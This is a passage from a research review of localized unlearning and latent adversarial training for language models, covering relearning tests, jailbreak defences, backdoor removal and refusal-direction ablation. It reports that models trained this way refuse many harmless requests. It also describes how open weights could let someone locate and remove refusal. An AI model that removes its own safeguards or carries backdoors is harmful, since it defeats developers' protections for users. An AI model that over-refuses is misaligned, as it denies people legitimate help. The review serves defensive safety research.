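The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then asked about the other half. One athlete's sport says almost nothing about another's, so if the facts are really gone, this retraining shouldn't bring back the others. If the edit has only blocked the route to them, the retraining may reopen it for everyone. (Deeb and Roger had introduced this test earlier in 2024.)

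As much as 63% of the forgotten information returned after causal-tracing edits, compared with only about 20% after lookup edits. Guessing among three sports would be right a third of the time, so 20% is not evidence that the old facts survived.

In the paper's appendix, training the whole model, all the MLPs or even random components also gave "competitive" results, which makes this result look less impressive. The test is good evidence that output tracing makes edits fragile, but weaker evidence that finding the lookup layers makes them robust.

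The relearning test was also informative on only one task. When the researchers had edited the models to assign every athlete in a sport to golf, every model relearned the original sport completely. This was expected, because half the basketball players are enough to reveal the pattern. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7%, whatever the edit. The multiple-choice test also separated the methods less clearly on whole sports, with lookup only slightly ahead.

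Guo and colleagues also tested the edits with probes trained on athletes whose sports they had not edited. After output-tracing edits, the probes still identified the edited athletes' old sports almost perfectly in early layers. After lookup edits, they identified the old sports much less often and detected the new ones in earlier layers.

This follows partly from the design, since an edit to late layers cannot change the activations in earlier ones. It confirms that the old fact can still be read, but is little evidence of how easily anyone could extract it. In Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model did about as well on this test as editing the lookup layers.

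The paper shows that a model can pass the usual test of unlearning while keeping the fact, and that editing the lookup layers avoids this better than output tracing does. It is less clear how far the method extends, since researchers had to find the layers by hand, for short facts that link a subject to a single answer. Knowledge of how to make a weapon isn't stored as one word per subject, and there is no obvious probe for it.

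### Facts planted in known weights

In all this work, a failed edit could be the result of bad localization, because nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided this problem by controlling where the facts were stored. They trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on questions and answers about invented authors. For the facts they would later remove, they let the training change only a random 10% of the vectors in which MLPs are thought to store knowledge. They then tried to unlearn those facts by changing either the same 10% or a different 10%.

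With four unlearning methods and two models, targeting the right location did not give a significantly better balance between forgetting and remembering than targeting the wrong one. This is the most serious challenge to the idea behind *Mechanistic Unlearning*, because the experiment was set up so that the right location was known exactly.

*CLUE* (2025) reports that localized methods preserve a model's other abilities much better than ordinary fine-tuning does. If editing randomly chosen weights works as well as editing the localized ones, some of that benefit may come from changing fewer weights, regardless of which ones.

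But Lee and colleagues measured what the model forgot and kept immediately after unlearning, not how easily the facts came back. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *LACUNA*. They planted the personal details of invented people in known weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They then unlearned some of the details and scored each method on whether it had changed the right weights, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, even though it seemed to make the model forget well. A simple method given the true location scored 0.915.

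Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on other people's details and prompted each one 200 times for the details that were meant to have been removed. The method that used the true location leaked the fewest email addresses, but it was no better than the best existing method for phone and driver's licence numbers. It also used a different training objective from the other methods, so this comparison isolates the effect of location less well than Lee and colleagues' experiment.

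The two results can both be right. There are many sets of weights one could change to stop a model from giving an answer, but changing the ones that hold the fact may make that fact harder to recover. Guo and colleagues argued something close to this, although neither study tested their lookup method.

A third experiment with planted facts supports the sceptics. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) identified almost perfectly which weights held 36 planted facts, scoring 0.981 on the same kind of scale. Yet the storage location was the better of two places to edit for only 17 of the facts, about what chance would give. For 35 of the 36, the better place was a small set of added weights known as LoRA. Qian and colleagues therefore recommend choosing weights by the predicted effect of the actual unlearning update, including its side effects.

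### Moving circuits and multi-step questions

Even a correct account of where a fact is stored can go out of date, because further training changes the model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked circuits in two models during fine-tuning and found that the important attention components shifted a great deal while the MLPs stayed fairly stable. They think localized editing appears successful largely because it has been tested on factual knowledge, which is stored mostly in MLPs. If they are right, Guo and colleagues picked a favourable case, and their approach may not work for skills that depend on attention.

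Changing a stored fact also doesn't ensure that the model will use the new one. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) edited facts with ROME in GPT-2 XL. The model then answered 61.5% of direct questions with the new fact, but only 12.5% of questions that required further steps, such as naming the head of state of a person's country of citizenship.

They did much better when they used EAP-IG, the successor to Syed's method, to find the circuit for a multi-step question and trained only the components in it. This raised the multi-step score to 49.0%, compared with 40.5% for the best rival. So output tracing can guide an edit well when the traced task includes the reasoning that the edit should affect. But their scores measure use of the new fact, so they don't show whether the old one is gone.

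### Choosing the location before training

If knowledge is hard to find after training, a developer could decide in advance where the model will store it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each layer for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. After training, they set those weights to zero.

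They then fine-tuned the model on a mixture of biology and other text to see how fast the knowledge returned. The model took 350 steps to reach the level of a normally trained model. A normally trained model that had unlearned biology through RMU, a widely used method that disrupts activations on the unwanted material, took 50. A model that had never seen the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also took 350 steps, so by this measure the removal was about as thorough as leaving the material out of training.

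Reserving weights for unwanted material is less sensitive to labelling errors than leaving the material out of training. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text still mainly changed the weights reserved for Spanish, so the model had apparently begun to sort the text without labels.

The method made training on general knowledge about 6% slower. The researchers used models that were tiny by current standards, and measured how well the models predicted biology text, not whether the models could help with anything dangerous. They also expect that someone could still supply the missing information in a prompt.

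The main practical obstacle is that a developer must choose what to isolate before training begins. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied the same masking rule to a model that had already finished its initial training, adding new removable parts to hold the hazardous knowledge. The rule kept new hazardous material out of the original parts but did not remove what they already contained. Less of that knowledge remained there when two further mechanisms were added to move it into the removable parts.

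## Does training against attacks on activations remove harmful behaviour?

Unlike the methods in the previous section, latent adversarial training (LAT) doesn't require anyone to find or choose the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge. An optimiser searches for changes to a model's activations that bring out the harmful behaviour, and further training then teaches the model to behave well despite them. Sheshadri and colleagues, including Phillip Guo, Aidan Ewart and Stephen Casper, tested a targeted form of LAT in the 2024 paper that thanks Syed. They argued that ordinary fine-tuning mostly suppresses harmful abilities, and that attacking the activations might help remove the circuits behind them.

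### Attacking activations instead of text

Ordinary adversarial training searches for input text that makes a model misbehave, then trains the model to respond well to it. The search is slow because text is made of separate tokens, which can't be changed gradually. It may also miss some of the text that triggers misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study of models with hidden bad behaviour, found that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise the trigger for that behaviour more accurately, which hides the behaviour instead of removing it.

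LAT leaves the text alone and changes the activations. Let $f_\theta$ be the part of the model that turns a prompt $x$ into activations at some layer, and $g_\theta$ the part that turns those activations into an answer, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Let $y$ be the good answer, $\tilde{y}$ the harmful one, and $\mathcal{L}$ the cross-entropy loss. Targeted LAT repeats two steps:

1. With the weights fixed, an adversary looks for a change $\delta$ to the activations, no longer than a set limit $\epsilon$, that makes the harmful answer likely:

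$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big), \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon$$

2. With that change in place, training adjusts the weights to make the good answer likely:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Suppose the adversary raises the probability of the harmful answer from 1% to 90%, leaving a 5% probability of refusal. The model's loss is then 3.0, and the second step changes the weights to reduce it.

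The limit stops the adversary from overwriting the request. If the limit is 5 and the search reaches a change of (6, 8), which has length 10, the search shrinks the change to (3, 4) and continues from there. Sheshadri and colleagues usually attacked four layers at once, and only at the tokens of the prompt. They also trained on ordinary text without any attack, to protect the model's general abilities. After training, the model runs with no changes to its activations.

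Untargeted LAT, which earlier studies used, gives the adversary a vaguer goal:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big), \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon$$

The untargeted adversary only has to make the good answer unlikely, so it succeeds if the model produces nonsense instead of a refusal. The targeted adversary has to make the model produce the behaviour the developer wants to remove. In Llama-3-8B, untargeted LAT damaged general performance less than targeted LAT did and protected about as well against most of the six kinds of attack, but much worse against two.

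### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The strongest existing jailbreak defence that Sheshadri and colleagues compared with LAT was R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defence), which generates adversarial suffixes throughout training and teaches the model to refuse despite them. They also tried embedding-space training, which works like LAT but changes only the embeddings, before the first layer.

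The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-chat, including success rates for three of the six kinds of attack. Compute is relative to plain refusal training.

| Training | MMLU | Reworded requests | Prefilling | Optimised suffixes | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 17.7% | 27.7% | 16.8% | 0 |
| Refusal training | 45.6% | 12.2% | 10.6% | 21.0% | 1 |
| R2D2 | 44.1% | 6.5% | 7.3% | 0.7% | 6,558 |
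| Refusal and embedding-space training | 44.8% | 3.0% | 4.3% | 1.9% | 9 |
| The same with LAT | 45.4% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 0.7% | 9 |

The LAT model did as well as R2D2 or better on every measure but one, across six attacks and three tests of general performance. Its training needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model and about 36 times fewer GPU hours.

However, embedding-space training had already achieved most of this with the same amount of compute. Only the comparison between the last two rows isolates what LAT adds, and the differences are small. With three training runs per method, the drop from 1.9% to 0.7% on optimised suffixes is the only one of the three differences that clearly exceeds the variation between runs. LAT also lowered the score on a conversation benchmark from 0.622 to 0.586.

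The gains in Llama-3-8B look larger. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 48.8% to 13.5% with refusal training, and to 6.8% in the model with LAT, while MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. But the model with LAT also had embedding-space training, and the researchers didn't test it without LAT, so LAT's share of the improvement is unknown.

The authors used an automated grader to identify successful attacks. After checking by hand, they estimate that in some cases most of the successes it counted may have been false positives, so the true success rates may be lower. They also jailbroke the finished Llama-3 model, though they found it relatively difficult.

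### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be any string of text, so a developer who doesn't know it is unlikely to find it by searching. LAT offers a way to train against the backdoor without finding the trigger. If the trigger works by pushing the activations into a certain state, an adversary may be able to push them into a similar state directly, and training can then correct the model's behaviour in that state.

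Sheshadri and colleagues tried this on five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers when a prompt contained a secret phrase. They trained the models using direct preference optimisation (DPO), with and without LAT. DPO uses pairs of answers to train a model to favour one over the other. A separate model then scored how safe the answers were.

| Backdoored model | Score with trigger, before | After DPO | After DPO with LAT |
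|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12.1 | −12.7 | 1.6 |
| 2 | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| 3 | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| 4 | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| 5 | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

DPO alone improved three of the five models and made one slightly worse, but left every score below zero. Adding LAT greatly improved all five and usually lowered MMLU by about one point or less. The triggers probably still had some effect, because the same models scored between 3.1 and 4.3 without them.

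In a talk about the paper, *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, the speaker calls the results "about as encouraging as they could be" for LAT as a solution to sleeper agents. That's fair for these five models, but they were an easier case than the phrase suggests, because all five backdoors led to the same broad kind of harmful answer and the researchers trained against a dataset of harmful text. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does would have no such target for the adversary.

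Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, write that existing backdoor defences, including one that trains against changes to the embeddings, work inconsistently across models and attacks. They also found that the direction behind a backdoor can overlap with the directions that control refusal, so removing it carelessly makes a model more willing to answer harmful requests. Their method edits the weights to remove the backdoor direction while preserving four refusal directions. Unlike LAT, it requires the developer to know the trigger.

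### Unlearning dangerous knowledge

For unlearning, Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to existing methods, including RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). RMU retrains a model so that its activations at one layer become useless on unwanted text and stay the same on everything else. If $h$ is the activation for a token in the model under training, and $h_0$ is the one in the original model, RMU minimises

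$$\underbrace{\lVert h - c\,u\rVert^2}_{\text{unwanted text}} \;+\; \alpha\,\underbrace{\lVert h - h_0\rVert^2}_{\text{other text}}$$

averaged over tokens. Here $u$ is a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The first term drags every activation on the unwanted text towards the same arbitrary point. With LAT, an adversary meanwhile changes the activations just before that layer to help the model predict the unwanted text.

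They also tested gradient ascent, a cruder method that trains the model to give the unwanted text a low probability. They aimed to remove Zephyr-7B's hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, which they measured with multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%.

They then ran a severe relearning test, training each model repeatedly on two examples of the removed material. For models unlearned without LAT, this closed an average of 74.7% of the gap with the original model. For those unlearned with LAT, it closed 59.9%. Two examples can hardly contain the answers to a whole exam, so much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

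The authors conclude that LAT makes models more resistant to relearning, but their biology scores support a weaker claim. The original model scored 62.5%.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | Points regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 37.4% | 63.0% | 25.6 |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 26.9% | 55.4% | 28.5 |
| RMU | 31.9% | 50.3% | 18.4 |
| RMU with LAT | 25.0% | 43.0% | 18.0 |

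RMU models regained almost the same number of points with LAT as without it (6.6 in both cases for cybersecurity). The models with LAT finished lower because they started lower, and they regained a smaller percentage of what they had lost because they had lost more. The comparison for gradient ascent is less clear, since the model without LAT recovered everything and could not have regained more. So LAT improved the unlearning, but there is little sign that it made the lost knowledge harder to recover.

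In a milder test, Llama-2-7B-chat also revealed less about Harry Potter after unlearning with LAT. When prompts included summaries of the books, LAT reduced the model's familiarity score from 0.116 to 0.039, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by 1.7 points.

Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results support the hypothesis that LAT removes harmful circuits but "do not yet confirm" it. They didn't look for those circuits before and after training. They also warn that the method is hard to tune, because the results depend on the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation.

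### What LAT does to the refusal direction

One study, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025), did examine a model's internals after LAT. It compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one with embedding-space training and one with LAT. It used the untargeted form of LAT at a single layer, so its findings may not apply to the targeted method.

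The researchers took 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and computed the difference in activations for each pair. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation in these differences. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the LAT model, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after embedding-space training. The researchers had expected LAT to spread refusal across more directions, but LAT concentrated it in fewer.

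To see whether this mattered, they computed a refusal direction for each model and ablated it while the models responded to 520 harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests each model still refused.

| Model | Its own direction removed | Original model's direction removed | LAT model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding-space training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
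| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT makes a model more robust to attacks using refusal directions from other models and more vulnerable to attacks using its own, but the differences from the original model are small. The LAT model refused 16.9% of requests after its own direction was removed, compared with 20.4% for the original, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The intervals also overlap for the apparent gain in robustness to attacks using the original model's direction.

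The last column shows a stronger result. Removing the LAT model's direction weakened refusal the most in all three models, and the LAT model withstood this best. The original model looks safer in the first column partly because its own direction captures less of how it refuses. Anyone with its weights could apply LAT to a copy, extract the better direction and remove that from the original. On this reading, LAT makes refusal slightly harder to remove but easier to locate, and the second effect is a drawback for a developer who publishes weights.

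### Tests in 2026

More recent comparisons agree that LAT blocks many jailbreaks, but they also found that it makes models refuse more harmless requests, which the original tests had largely missed. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that Llama-3-8B still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained the same model with targeted LAT, and its refusals on a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 10% to 38%. In Qwen2.5-7B, they rose from 6% to 22%.

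*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger effect on a harder set of such requests, with Qwen3-8B refusing 53% of them before LAT and 99% afterwards. Both teams used different data and settings from the original and were promoting rival methods, so their results may not show LAT at its best. But a model that refuses nearly everything suspicious will also score well against jailbreaks, so low attack success rates are less impressive unless researchers also report over-refusal.

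Merzouk and colleagues reduced the problem by changing what the model learned to do under attack. They trained Qwen3-8B to disagree with statements such as "I insult people" while an adversary pushed its activations towards agreement. Training on only 66 statements and no harmful requests brought jailbreak success close to zero, and the model refused 66% of the harmless requests.

Chen and colleagues think the problem is instead that each adversary steers the model towards one fixed harmful answer. For example, targeted LAT only lowered the harmfulness score of code-based attacks on Llama-3-8B from 22.3 to 19.2 out of 100. Training against many different perturbations at once lowered it to 8.3. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, 64 varied perturbations worked as well as 512, which suggests that variety matters more than number.

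A developer also can't adjust LAT once training is over. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compares LAT with a method that steers activations while the model runs. LAT reached higher peak safety on three of four models, but steering let the researchers choose how much usefulness to give up. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering was about as safe as LAT and preserved usefulness much better.

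All these tests used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, as the 2024 paper did, so it is still unclear how LAT would work at larger scales. The nearest evidence comes from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, which studied adversarial training more generally. It found that larger models learn robustness from fewer examples but use compute less efficiently in doing so. Attackers gained more than defenders from extra compute at every size studied, although the trends suggest that defenders of large models might eventually have the advantage.
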